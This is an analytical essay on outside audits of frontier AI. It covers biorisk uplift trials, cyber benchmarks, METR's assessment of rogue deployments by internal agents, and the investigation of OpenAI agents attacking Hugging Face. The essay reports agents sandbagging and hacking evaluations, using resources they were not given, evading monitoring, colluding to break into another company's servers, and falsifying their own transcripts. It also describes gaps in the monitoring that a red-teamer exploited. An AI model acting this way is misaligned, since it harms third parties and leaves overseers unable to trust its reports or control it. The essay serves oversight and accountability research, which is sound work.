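METR's *gpt-oss methodology review* (2025) had a narrow scope. It covered only recommendations that OpenAI could carry out within 14 business days, and METR did not assess whether releasing the weights was a good idea. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve its post. At OpenAI's request, METR removed a reference to an unpublished draft, though it said its conclusions did not change. OpenAI said it had adopted 9 of METR's 17 recommendations, but the figures in METR's table add up to 8.

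METR and OpenAI disagreed mainly about the High threshold. METR asked for clear criteria, such as which expert scores a model would have to beat. OpenAI first replied that it made a holistic judgement, and later that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology, which it did not share. Outsiders therefore cannot check the claim that gpt-oss and o3 are both below High, although they can examine the evidence that gpt-oss is generally weaker than o3. By the standard of the 2020 proposal for verifiable claims, the claim that both are below High is too vague to refute.

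### Knowledge tests and expert red-teaming

OpenAI's definition of High refers to what novices could do with a model's help, but its tests of gpt-oss involved no novices. Developers measure biological risk in several ways, and the more realistic methods cost more. In May 2025, Anthropic used several methods to decide what safeguards its model Claude Opus 4 needed. The table lists some of the main tests in the model's system card, the safety report that accompanies it.

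| Test | Anthropic's threshold for concern | Result for Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Virology questions with images | Average expert score of 22.1% | Above the threshold, as was the previous model |
| 33 questions about biological weapons | Matching or beating experts on more than 80% | Better than experts on 17 of 33 |
| Two long virology tasks for an AI agent | Below 50% no concern, above 80% serious concern | 83% and 72%, on the best of five attempts or a similar measure |
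| Three days of questioning by biosecurity experts | No fixed threshold | Substantially more risk in some areas, but with critical errors |
| Planning trial with human participants | Up to 2.8 times the control group's score acceptable, 5 times or more a significant risk | 2.53 times |

Knowledge tests cost little to run, so a developer can repeat them for every new model, but many are now too easy. The virology test cannot show which model is more dangerous once every new model beats the experts. In *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that many tasks in such tests are no longer informative, but the harder ones still are, and recent models have improved most on those. A high score also shows only that the model knows the answer, not that it would help a novice, who may not know what to ask or may fail to notice when the model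 is wrong.

In expert red-teaming, biosecurity specialists hold long conversations with the model to see whether it gives dangerous help. They can follow up on a vague answer and recognise when a missing step would ruin the plan. But they already know the subject, so they have to guess what a novice would get from the same conversation. Red-teaming also lacks a control group to show what the novice could have found without the model.

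In an uplift trial, researchers give novices a task with the model, give a control group the same task without it, and compare how well the two groups do. In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) credited only Anthropic, out of seven leading developers, with running one.

### The planning trial for Claude Opus 4

Anthropic had participants spend up to two days writing a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, in groups of eight to ten. The control group had only basic internet resources. Others also had Claude with its safeguards removed. Specialists at the consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed rubric.

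The control group scored 25% on average, participants with the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 scored 42%, and those with Claude Opus 4 scored 63%. Every participant's plan contained critical failures and would not have worked as written.

The ratio for Opus 4, 2.53, is below the 2.8 that Anthropic considered acceptable, but the company said it was too close to rule out a dangerous level of uplift. The trial supports this caution because it was too small to show that the true ratio is below 2.8. Anthropic gives a range of plus or minus 13 percentage points for both averages but does not say what the range means. If it is the standard deviation among about nine people in each group, the 95% confidence interval for the ratio is roughly 1.8 to 3.6. If it is a 95% interval around each average, the interval for the ratio is wider.

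*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), which compares uplift studies, lists two earlier trials that found no significant uplift: a 2024 trial with 15 teams and another with 30 experts using Claude 3. The models in 2025 were much better, and Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) treats the planning trial as an update to this older research. It also acknowledges that a written plan is an imperfect stand-in for an attack, which would require materials, persistence and practical skill.

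### What happened in a real laboratory

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested practical skill directly. They recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience and randomly assigned 77 to use leading chatbots and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked without human guidance on tasks that model the steps of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The chatbots' safety filters were off, and the staff who judged the results did not know which group a sample came from.

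The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 chatbot users did (5.2%), as did five of the 76 people who had only the internet (6.6%). The ratio of the first rate to the second is 0.79, but with so few successes the result could easily have favoured the chatbot users. Two more successes among them would have raised the ratio to 1.18.

A confidence interval shows how much the result leaves open. A common approximation works with the logarithm of the ratio, whose standard error depends mainly on the number of successes:

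√(1/4 − 1/77 + 1/5 − 1/76) ≈ 0.65

Adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors gives the 95% interval:

exp(ln 0.79 ± 1.96 × 0.65) ≈ 0.22 to 2.83

Hong and colleagues used a method that works better for small counts and got a range of 0.24 to 2.62. The trial is therefore compatible with chatbots reducing a novice's chance of success by about three quarters or multiplying it by about two and a half. As with a clean run of safety tests, seeing no effect limits how large the effect could be but does not show that it is zero.

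The trial was too small because the work proved much harder than expected. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without chatbots and 40% with them. At the rates they observed, they had only a 73% chance of detecting even a tripling of the odds. If chatbots make no difference and 6.6% of novices succeed, a trial would need about 460 people in each group for an 80% chance of ruling out a doubling, by the approximation above. That is six times as many people as this trial had, each working in a laboratory for eight weeks.

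Other results from the trial suggest that chatbots helped somewhat. More chatbot users succeeded at growing cells (69% against 55%), and they did so about six days sooner. Chatbot users also did better at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. Combining all five tasks, the researchers estimated that chatbots made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a range of 0.74 to 2.62. This estimate is probably a better guide than the main result, although the researchers chose the analysis after seeing how few people had finished.

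In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) found a much larger effect when novices worked entirely on computers. Novices with access to language models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (interval 2.63 to 6.87). The models alone often did better than the novices using them.

One explanation for the gap is that laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, which text conveys poorly. Participants in both groups of the laboratory trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single chatbot. But *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, November 2026) challenged that explanation, drawing on the participants' conversations and notebooks. It examined a choice of materials that participants could have made entirely on a computer. The original analysis counted 56 chatbot users as choosing correctly,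 but the new one found that only 29 had used a combination and method that could have worked, and 12 of those succeeded. Many of the others may have failed because of bad advice rather than poor laboratory technique.

Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes. If so, a repeat of the trial could find more uplift with the same novices. In an older pilot by Anthropic, all eight participants did surprisingly well at basic laboratory work, with or without Claude, which also casts doubt on how much protection inexperience provides. In *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) argue that biosecurity experts risk relying too heavily on that protection.

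### Ruling a risk in and ruling it out

Anthropic distinguishes evaluations that rule out a dangerous capability from those that rule it in. A rule-out test is a task that a dangerous model should be able to do, such as answering questions as well as an expert. If a well-prompted model fails, the developer can conclude that it is below the threshold. Passing does not prove that the model is dangerous, because causing real harm requires more than answering questions. A rule-in test has to show that the model provides the dangerous help, which usually takes a trial with people.

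Rule-out tests take fewer resources and work well while models are weak. As models improve, they start to score too high for these tests to rule out danger, long before anyone has run a trial large enough to show that they are dangerous. Anthropic, for example, had not shown Claude Opus 4 to be either dangerous or safe. The model's knowledge scores were high and its result in the planning trial was close to the limit, but all the plans had serious flaws.

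Anthropic released the model with its AI Safety Level 3 protections, which include filters that monitor conversations and block a narrow range of help with weapons. Anthropic described this step as "precautionary and provisional", as quoted by Ho and Berg (2025) in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk of developing bioweapons?* According to Wallace and colleagues, OpenAI had also treated ChatGPT agent, released a few weeks before gpt-oss, as having High capability in biology.

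The argument for this precaution is that unnecessary filters cost money and sometimes block a legitimate biologist, while leaving filters out of a dangerous model could contribute to a pandemic. Waiting for better evidence is not much of an alternative, because the evidence arrives too late. The laboratory trial began in June 2025, and when its results came out the following February, newer models were already in use.

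But a developer that adds safeguards whenever it is unsure has less reason to pay for a trial that would show whether the model has the capability. An auditor can then no longer rely on a claim that the model lacks it, and has to test whether the safeguards work. Anthropic has since put less weight on ruling a capability in or out and more on an overall assessment of risk, according to *Section 2*, a summary of its system card for Claude Mythos Preview (2026). That is probably a more honest way to describe the evidence, but it gives outsiders fewer definite claims to check.

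The higher thresholds raise the same difficulty. Before releasing Claude Mythos 5.1 in 2026, Anthropic concluded that the model could not replace the rare expertise a well-resourced team would need to create a novel biological or chemical weapon. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment, found that this conclusion depended heavily on labor-intensive evaluations. Such evaluations are much harder for someone else to repeat than automated tests.

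Filters are not an option for an open-weight model, so if OpenAI had been unable to rule out a dangerous capability in gpt-oss, the cautious choice would have been to keep the weights private. A developer that cannot show that a model's danger is small can still compare it with rival models and argue that it adds little danger. That argument becomes weaker as the rivals become more capable.

### Cyber tests after the old ones filled up

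Hacking ability is easier to test than biological risk because testers can let a model attack a simulated network and see whether it gets in, without recruiting novices or building a laboratory. Even so, many of the hacking tests in use when OpenAI released gpt-oss had become too easy by the spring of 2026.

The most common tests were capture-the-flag challenges, in which a player exploits a flaw in a program to find a hidden piece of text. These challenges quickly stopped being useful. On Cybench, a public set of 40, Claude Opus 4.5 solved 89% of the tasks Anthropic used, and both Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview solved all of them, according to *Section 3*, from the same summary of Anthropic's system card. Testers call a benchmark saturated when it can no longer measure improvement.

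A dangerous model can look ordinary on a saturated benchmark. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* describes early comparisons in which Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 looked similar on benchmarks that both had nearly maxed out. Newer tests showed that one version of Mythos Preview was much better at writing attack code, a difference that an auditor relying on the older scores would have missed.

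Such challenges also test one skill at a time, whereas a real attack may involve dozens of steps across several machines. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) therefore built a simulated company network called "The Last Ones". Taking it over requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a person about 20 hours. In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the whole attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts.

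The following month, AISI reported that a newer version of the same model completed it in 6 of 10 attempts. With only ten attempts each, the difference between 3 and 6 successes could be due to chance. But the newer version also succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts on a second network, "Cooling Tower", which no model had previously solved, and that result is harder to attribute to chance. AISI noted that an updated version can noticeably change the estimate of what a model can do. A certificate that gives only the model's name could therefore cover a version that nobody tested.

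Testers have responded with harder and more realistic tasks. In June 2026, Irregular, a company that tests models for OpenAI and Anthropic, released a benchmark whose tasks include taking control of remote machines and reaching restricted networks, according to Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026). By the time of Mythos 5.1, Anthropic was reporting results on newer tests such as ExploitBench and ExploitGym.

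AISI's networks still lack some of the defences of a well-protected company, such as staff who notice an intruder and respond. AISI also gives the model access to the network at the start. So a successful attack shows that the model can take over a small, poorly defended network, but not that it could defeat a bank's security team.

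## Auditing a company's internal agents: METR's 2026 Frontier Risk Report

In AISI's simulated networks, the model starts with access. An outside hacker would first have to break in, but an AI company's own agents normally begin inside the network. Staff use them to write code and run jobs on the company's computers, and the model behind them may be one that nobody outside the company has seen. In early 2026, METR examined whether such agents could escape human control at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It published the results on 19 May in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*.

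### Why a test before release comes too late

Tests before release help a company decide whether the public should have a model. By then, its own staff may have been using the model for months, and an agent could already have done damage. Shevlane and colleagues had raised the possibility of testing a model before the company's own engineers used it, but published evaluations have mostly appeared when a model reached the public. This delay matters more if companies keep their strongest models to themselves. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* (2026), a commentary on METR's findings, describes Anthropic's Mythos Preview as the start of a period in which companies may use models internally that are much more powerful than any they sell.

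METR had been making this argument since 2025. Its essay *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* called for better internal monitoring, published policies that also cover models the public cannot use, and stronger protection for whistleblowers. In its *November 2025 progress report*, METR proposed to do some of the checking itself by assessing each company as a whole at regular intervals and combining the results into a public assessment of the industry.

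A company needs its own assessment because the same model can be harmless in one workplace and dangerous in another. Suppose two companies use identical agents, but one lets an agent start cloud jobs with all the permissions of the engineer who launched it, while the other requires a person to approve each job. Testing the model alone would give the same result for both. As 80,000 Hours points out, such a test leaves out the company's security, which determines whether a misbehaving agent has an opportunity to cause harm.

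An assessment of a whole company is harder to keep up to date, though, because permissions and monitoring can change within hours and there is no product launch to mark when a new audit is due. METR therefore designed the exercise to be repeated periodically.

### What the companies gave METR

The assessment covered 16 February to 16 March 2026. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model or models at that time. According to 80,000 Hours, METR does not say whether Mythos Preview was one of them, so readers cannot tell whether the findings apply to that model.

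METR also saw the raw chains of thought, which can reveal misbehaviour that the final answer hides. In one case that 80,000 Hours describes, a model got hold of the answer key to its test. A tester who saw only its answer would have taken it for an honest, imperfect attempt, but the chain of thought showed that the model had made the answer worse on purpose because a perfect score might make the human operator suspicious.

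METR asked the companies for facts that no outsider could measure. The companies described what their models could do, how staff used and monitored AI, and the pace of progress. They also privately reported some incidents of misbehaviour. METR had tried a smaller version of this with OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), OpenAI's answers to an "assurance checklist" made METR more confident that its test results were not misleading.

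METR wrote a private report for each company. Each company then approved which non-public information METR could disclose, and METR wrote the public report. The companies received a draft a week before publication but had no right to approve it. METR made minor edits in response to their comments. In some earlier work, companies could review and approve METR's reports before anyone else saw them.

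The terms still gave the companies a good deal of control. They could redact or anonymise any non-public fact about themselves, and METR told readers about a redaction only if it judged the fact highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. METR states that the companies redacted nothing important to those conclusions apart from the exceptions noted in the report, but it concedes that some interesting supporting details were removed without notice.

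A company could also leave the pilot silently, for any reason, until it approved the use of its non-public information. Readers therefore cannot know whether more than four companies started. METR's home page lists Amazon, along with the other four, among the companies with which it has piloted frontier risk assessments. Amazon may have taken part in a different pilot, but under these terms readers cannot tell whether it did or whether it left this one.

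### Rogue deployments

METR concentrated on one kind of accident, the rogue deployment, in which a set of agents runs autonomously without human knowledge or permission. For example, an engineer might ask an agent to fix a bug, and the agent might start copies of itself that keep working on spare machines after the engineer has gone home. This would count as a rogue deployment even if the copies did nothing dramatic, because the company would have lost track of agents running on its own computers.

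Rogue deployments differ in how hard they are to find and stop. A minimal one might last only until someone checked the list of running jobs. A more robust one could stay hidden during an active investigation or survive a determined effort to shut it down. METR had to judge how robust a deployment the agents of early 2026 could achieve.

The report organised the evidence under means (the harmful actions an agent is able to take), motive (whether it might attempt them) and opportunity (whether the attempt could succeed against the company's safeguards). Means and motive correspond to the capabilities and propensities that other evaluations measure, while opportunity depends on the company.

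### Means: strong engineers, poor conspirators

METR used four of its own benchmarks, two from elsewhere, and eight open-ended challenges that ranged from hacking METR's infrastructure to working out how to imitate sunlight. According to 80,000 Hours, the strongest models completed almost all of METR's software tasks, including some that would take a human professional 10 or 20 hours. METR's *Progress Report March – June 2026* describes agents finishing work that would take people weeks on the MirrorCode benchmark, which requires an agent to recreate a complex program without seeing its source code.

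In all of these tasks, an agent can try a change, see at once whether it helped, and try again. Agents did much worse when progress was hard to check or a failed attempt set them back. 80,000 Hours reports that Claude Opus 4.7 made nothing in four runs when it was given $5,000 and four days of internet access and told to make as much money as possible.

METR found the same weakness in strategic judgement, stealth and anticipating an opponent, all of which a lasting rogue deployment would require. In one test, the best internal Anthropic models had to tell 16 effective strategies for evading the company's monitoring from 16 ineffective ones, and they scored near chance. With only 32 strategies, the test is rather coarse. If models judged each strategy once, guessing would produce between 11 and 21 right answers about 95% of the time, and a model that was right 60% of the time would usually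 score in that range too. But agents also made obvious mistakes when they attempted sabotage, such as giving incoherent justifications, which makes the overall finding more convincing than it would be from this test alone.

### Motive: getting the task done

An agent could start a rogue deployment just to complete a task, without any secret long-term ambition. Developers train agents by rewarding them for completing tasks, and sometimes reward them for only appearing to. Extra computing power helps with almost any task, and agents usually have a limited allowance. In an example from 80,000 Hours, Claude Opus 4.6 was told to solve a problem using an older model, GPT-3.5, but the account for accessing it had no credit left. Opus noted that the scorer checked only the output, then searched the internet for someone offering a free AI model and used that instead.

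Cheating was common on the hardest tasks. *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving*, an advocacy newsletter from Secure AI Now, reports that at least 16% of the apparently successful runs on METR's longest tasks involved hacking the evaluation or other cheating. Counting every apparent success would therefore overstate the number of honest ones by at least 19% (100 divided by 84). Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of attempts at one programming task once METR had made it hard enough. Companies report much lower rates in their system cards. 80,000 Hours attributes the difference to task difficulty, because cheating becomes very frequent only when a task is extremely hard or impossible. A low cheating rate on easy tests is therefore weak evidence that agents will be honest on the hard work companies most want them to do.

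METR also collected incidents of misbehaviour and graded each for overreach and deceptiveness. Overreach is how far an agent knowingly went beyond what the user intended, for example by breaking out of a restricted environment or using resources it was not meant to have. Deceptiveness covers the steps it took to avoid detection, such as lying to users or erasing evidence. Secure AI Now reports 44 incidents. BestHub's *Can AI Go Rogue?*, a less authoritative summary, reports that at least 25 involved both overreach and deception, and that in five the agent took steps that could have fooled even a careful human reviewer.

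The 44 incidents show what agents have done, but not how often they do it. METR took them from system cards, private reports from the companies and its own tests. Nobody counted the uneventful runs in the same way, and a company that looks harder for misbehaviour will have more to report. A collection twice as large next year could mean that agents misbehave more or that monitoring has improved.

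Outside artificial scenarios, METR was also not aware of any agent that had taken egregious action to gain long-term power, which would be the most worrying kind of case. All the motives it observed were about finishing a task or seeming to finish it. This limits the risk, because an agent that only wants to pass a test has little reason to keep a rogue deployment going afterwards. The findings are weaker evidence that no model is hiding a longer-term goal, since a model that hid one well would leave few incidents to collect.

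### Opportunity: reasoning that monitors can read

An internal agent often has the same permissions as the employee who started it. The companies relied largely on monitoring to catch misuse of those permissions. A METR researcher who spent three weeks inside Anthropic acting as a hostile model found weaknesses that took only modest effort to exploit.

However, the researcher had an advantage over a real model because the monitors couldn't see the researcher's thinking. METR concluded that they would have caught the scheme almost immediately if they had seen the researcher's notes and brainstorming. Because of their design, the companies' most capable models in early 2026 could not carry out long chains of reasoning without a written chain of thought, which a monitor could read. An agent capable of planning a rogue deployment would therefore probably have had to write the plan down.

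### A small rogue deployment, but not a lasting one

METR concluded that internal agents in February and March 2026 plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but lacked the means to make them highly robust. The agents could not have hidden a deployment of significant scale from an active investigation, or kept one running against a high-priority effort to shut it down. METR had not found a rogue deployment at any of the companies, and did not give a numerical probability of one.

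The two halves of the conclusion fit together because starting a few unapproved jobs takes only a few correct steps, while keeping them hidden takes many. Agents would have to keep their access working, communicate without leaving suspicious traces and remain consistent with the company's logs and bills. Suppose that this takes 50 steps, any of which could expose the deployment, and that an agent gets each one right 95% of the time, independently of the others. It gets through all 50 with probability

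0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 0.08, or 8%.

If the agent improves to 99% on each step, the probability rises to 61%. These numbers are invented to illustrate how quickly protection could weaken if it depends on agents making mistakes. METR expected the plausible robustness of rogue deployments to increase substantially within months. Better safeguards could offset some of that increase, since an agent's chance of success at each step depends on the company's defences as well as the agent's skill.

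### What METR had to take on trust

The reassuring part of the conclusion depends more on trusting the companies than the alarming part does. A company has little reason to invent misbehaviour by its own agents, so an incident it reports is probably real. But METR also relied on company information about how the models work and how they were trained. For instance, the companies stated that they had not intentionally trained the models' reasoning to look legible. Such training might teach a model to write innocent-looking reasoning while doing something else.

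METR could check some of this. It measured how well models performed on four benchmarks without written reasoning, and ran experiments on how misleading their reasoning could be. But "not intentionally" does not rule out an accident in training that the company's own staff missed, and which they therefore could not report even if they answered sincerely. An auditor who examined the training records could give more assurance.

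METR's software tasks were also close to saturation, so they set a lower limit on the strongest models' ability but no upper one. A lower limit is enough to support the claim that agents could start a rogue deployment. To support the claim that agents could not sustain one, METR needed tasks that they failed, and it found these mainly in stealth and strategy. As with any failed test, the agents might have succeeded with better elicitation. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's November update, reports that capabilities are getting harder to measure.

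The conclusion is precise because it covers a four-week window, but for the same reason it dates quickly. METR published the report nine weeks after the window closed, and by then Mythos Preview had become the first model to take over AISI's simulated company network. Anyone who used the report in May to decide how much freedom to give an agent was relying on evidence about older models. By July, METR had a real incident to examine in its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), an attack by OpenAI agents on the AI platform Hugging Face.

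METR also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies on capabilities or safety. Customers and regulators can therefore learn something about the industry from the report, but not which company would notice a rogue deployment first. The report gives no credit to companies with unusually good safeguards and puts no particular pressure on those with poor ones to improve. A practical defence of this choice is that a public ranking would have given the lowest-ranked company the strongest reason to leave silently, and METR might then have published a more informative report about fewer companies.

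METR's dependence on companies' goodwill also affected smaller decisions. According to METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control*, it does not accept payment for its evaluations, but companies give it access to models and free use of them. A company that can end the relationship still has some power over its assessor. METR acknowledges that it set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions and sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment. METR deserves credit for disclosing this, and it stands by its conclusions. Even so, the auditor of a listed company would have trouble calling this arrangement independent in appearance.

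### Evidence before standards

Unlike most audits, the pilot also had no standard to audit against. Nobody has agreed how robust a rogue deployment would have to be before a company must restrict its agents, so METR could describe the risk but could not pass or fail any company.

Ajeya Cotra, one of the two METR researchers who led the project, thinks this is the right order of work. In a personal essay, *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argued that companies' claims about the risk of losing control of AI are too high-level and imprecise for anyone to verify or disprove. She therefore thinks outside investigators should concentrate on producing evidence, as scientists do, and publish as much of it as possible. Competitors could then copy safeguards that work, outside scientists could help write the standards, and readers could judge the evaluators and notice if a company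 had picked a friendly one.

Cotra's approach differs from the 2020 proposal for verifiable claims, under which developers would make precise statements for others to check. Her approach makes more sense while nobody knows which statements would matter. However, it leaves the company less accountable, because a company that has claimed nothing definite cannot be shown to have broken a commitment, however bad the evidence looks. It also depends on publication, and the pilot's redaction terms already limited what METR could publish.

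### The second round

METR tentatively planned to run a similar process in late 2026, but by early December it had not published a second Frontier Risk Report. METR lists one later risk assessment, which ran from August to October, but it covered only Anthropic and focused on how much AI was speeding up the company's own research.

METR had much deeper access this time. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked at Anthropic for more than eleven weeks and held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They also reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing power and the use of AI. METR estimated that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, though it would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. If the models are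 improving twice as fast, they now change about as much during a nine-week gap between an assessment and its publication as they previously did in eighteen weeks.

The public saw less of the evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reported that Anthropic had redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, with the stated aim of protecting information that could help competitors. METR could freely publish its highest-level conclusions about risk. It could also disclose that the redactions existed and how far its findings depended on the redacted evidence, a clearer rule than the pilot's. But readers had to trust METR's judgement on most of the points that mattered, which Cotra had warned against six weeks earlier.

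Independent evaluators' access is still expanding. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team had begun receiving "employee-like access" and that METR would publish the results of its risk assessments. Anthropic was also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture as evaluators.

But the terms vary even within one company. Five days after that announcement, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) published a METR review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, which they had agreed to do before the new arrangement. They worked only from Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part of the review. Anthropic redacted nothing, and Jurkovic and colleagues changed none of their conclusions during its review. They expected different terms for future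 work.

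## Investigating accidents: the Hugging Face attack and a UK test that reached a real project

METR's Frontier Risk Report estimated what agents inside AI companies could do without permission. Less than two months after its publication, agents at OpenAI broke into another company's servers, giving investigators a real case to study. An accident proves that a failure can happen, but investigators have only one instance to work from and must determine its causes from whatever records survive.

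### The attack on Hugging Face

In early July 2026, OpenAI was testing models on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent has to break into a program through one specified flaw and retrieve hidden data called a flag. It launched tens of thousands of agents and intended to keep them isolated from each other. Most of the agents later involved in the attack ran on a research model that OpenAI did not plan to release. About 5% ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model whose anti-hacking filters OpenAI had switched off for the test.

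ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30 to 40% of its targets are impossible to break into in the intended way. Agents given impossible tasks started looking for ways to cheat, and some found they could leave each other messages in a shared software repository. On 10 July, one agent found working login details exposed on the internet for Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and data. The next day, hundreds of agents joined an attack on the platform and got deep into its systems. Early on 12 July, many of them, including the main coordinators, stopped running for reasons METR could not determine. Hugging Face shut out the rest on 13 July.

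Hugging Face counted about 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. OpenAI took at least a week after the first misbehaviour to realise that its own models were responsible. By then Hugging Face had contacted the FBI.

OpenAI had received a warning on 4 July, when heavy traffic from agents brought down the shared repository. It investigated, paused some evaluations and switched to a fresh copy of the repository, which OpenAI says erased the messages agents had left there. It approved a restart on 7 July, and by the next day agents were communicating again.

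### Six days at OpenAI

OpenAI brought in outside investigators while its own inquiry was still under way. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, a group that works on controlling AI systems that may be untrustworthy, spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They had planned to spend two, but OpenAI invited them back twice to fill gaps they had pointed out. As in its other work, METR took no payment but accepted free use of the company's models, worth roughly $400,000 in this case.

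The investigators had more than 70,000 messages and files from the agents' main message board and about 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and raw chain of thought. They also questioned nine OpenAI researchers in some depth.

At first the investigators had only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. A sample chosen that way can show how agents attacked but not how many did not take part. On the last visit, OpenAI added 1,196 transcripts, some of them duplicates, from a search for any agent that had used the board. To check whether this set was reasonably complete, the investigators picked 100 messages at random and looked for the agent that had written each one. They concluded that they had transcripts from the agents responsible for well over 95% of the board's activity, although many of the transcripts had small gaps. Financial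 auditors test a ledger in much the same way, by picking delivery notes and looking for the matching entries.

OpenAI set the scope of the investigation, which covered the period from 26 June to 13 July and seven questions: the models involved, their instructions, their actions, their reasoning, any concealment, any collaboration, and whether the benchmark had contributed. It did not cover how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, or whether its planned fixes would help. The period also excluded the unauthorised message boards that agents had used in training since May, and most of the time during which agents compromised OpenAI's own infrastructure.

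OpenAI could redact any non-public information except the general scope and terms of the work. It allowed only thirty word-for-word excerpts from the agents' reasoning, compared with more than a hundred in the investigators' private report, and removed some context about how it had trained the research model. METR states that OpenAI redacted nothing else important to the conclusions, apart from exceptions noted in the report.

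The investigators could not run the research model either. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident, and said that even its own researchers had no access. This was a sensible way to contain a dangerous model, but it kept the investigators from testing explanations by putting the model back in the same situation.

### Delegating the reading to AI agents

Many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the word fragments that language models process. Even at one million tokens each, the transcripts would have taken a person reading 250 words a minute about 65,000 hours, or more than 30 working years. So the investigators delegated much of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, which produced well over a thousand pages.

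These agents were often unreliable. One missed a large amount of data while preparing a figure, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. They also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were reading about. In one case, an attacking agent used stolen login details to propose malicious code under an innocent description, and the analysis agent's account did not make clear that this was deceptive. A second analysis agent reviewed the episode and suggested that the first might have overstated the problem, because other agents on the message board had approved the plan.

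GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part in the attack. METR did not notice the model lying in its analysis, but was not confident it would have caught a lie. A model from another developer would have been less likely to share the attackers' blind spots. Sending confidential transcripts to a competitor would have been hard to arrange, but an open-weight model running on OpenAI's computers could have provided a second reading.

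### Scale and motive

About 1,200 agents used the main message board, and about 700 of them took part in the attack. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, more than 90% joined it.

METR concluded that the agents broke in mainly to find out how the benchmark was scored, rather than to steal solutions, as OpenAI had first reported. Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task. But they had read the ExploitGym paper and inferred that a scorer would also read their transcripts and reject a flag obtained in the wrong way. They were looking for records of other runs on Hugging Face that might show how to fool this scorer. OpenAI was not using any such check, so the agents could have passed by submitting the flags.

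If the agents had only been trying to get solutions, OpenAI could have concentrated on guarding those solutions. But if METR's account is right, OpenAI has more reason to remove impossible tasks, which pushed agents towards cheating, and to close the channels they used to organise.

The agents' written reasoning shows that they recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task. They joined because they expected the attack to help the group's research into cheating, and because they were generally inclined to help other agents. Some ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own chance of passing, so that others could learn from the result. Tests of one agent at a time would not have revealed this willingness to help the group, and would probably have underestimated what the agents could do, since METR believes the group reached milestones that even a long-running agent could not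 have reached alone.

### Records that agents had altered

In at least 96 of the transcripts, or about 7%, agents had falsified part of the record of what they did. The true share is probably somewhat higher, because the search missed some cases the investigators already knew about. Each alteration affected only a small part of a transcript, so the figure doesn't mean that 7% of the evidence was false. All the alterations METR found were small, obvious trials, and the agents' stated aim was always to fool the automated scorer, not people.

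Auditors usually worry that a company will falsify its own records. OpenAI stated that it had not redacted the transcripts, and the investigators saw no sign that it had. But even an honest company can hand over false records if its agents have altered them without its knowledge, so an auditor also has to find out which systems the agents could write to.

The usual remedy is a second record that the suspect could not reach, such as the bank's records in a financial audit. Investigators of the Hugging Face attack had some evidence of this kind in Hugging Face's account of when it cut off the agents, which agreed with the transcripts.

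The message board was harder to verify because agents had gained administrator rights over the computers hosting it by 19 July, and OpenAI did not copy it until 20 July. METR could not rule out that the agents had changed or deleted many messages, but thought it unlikely because every attempt METR saw had failed and the agents had little reason to do so. An aircraft cannot rewrite its flight recorder. The closest equivalent for agents would be a log on a separate machine that they could add to but not change.

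METR also argued that more extensive tampering was unlikely, because the trials it found were far from tampering that leaves no trace and it would have expected to see some cases in between. The argument is reasonable for these agents, although the search for such cases relied on the unreliable analysis agents. It will be weaker if later agents can start with a finished tool instead of developing one where investigators can see the failures.

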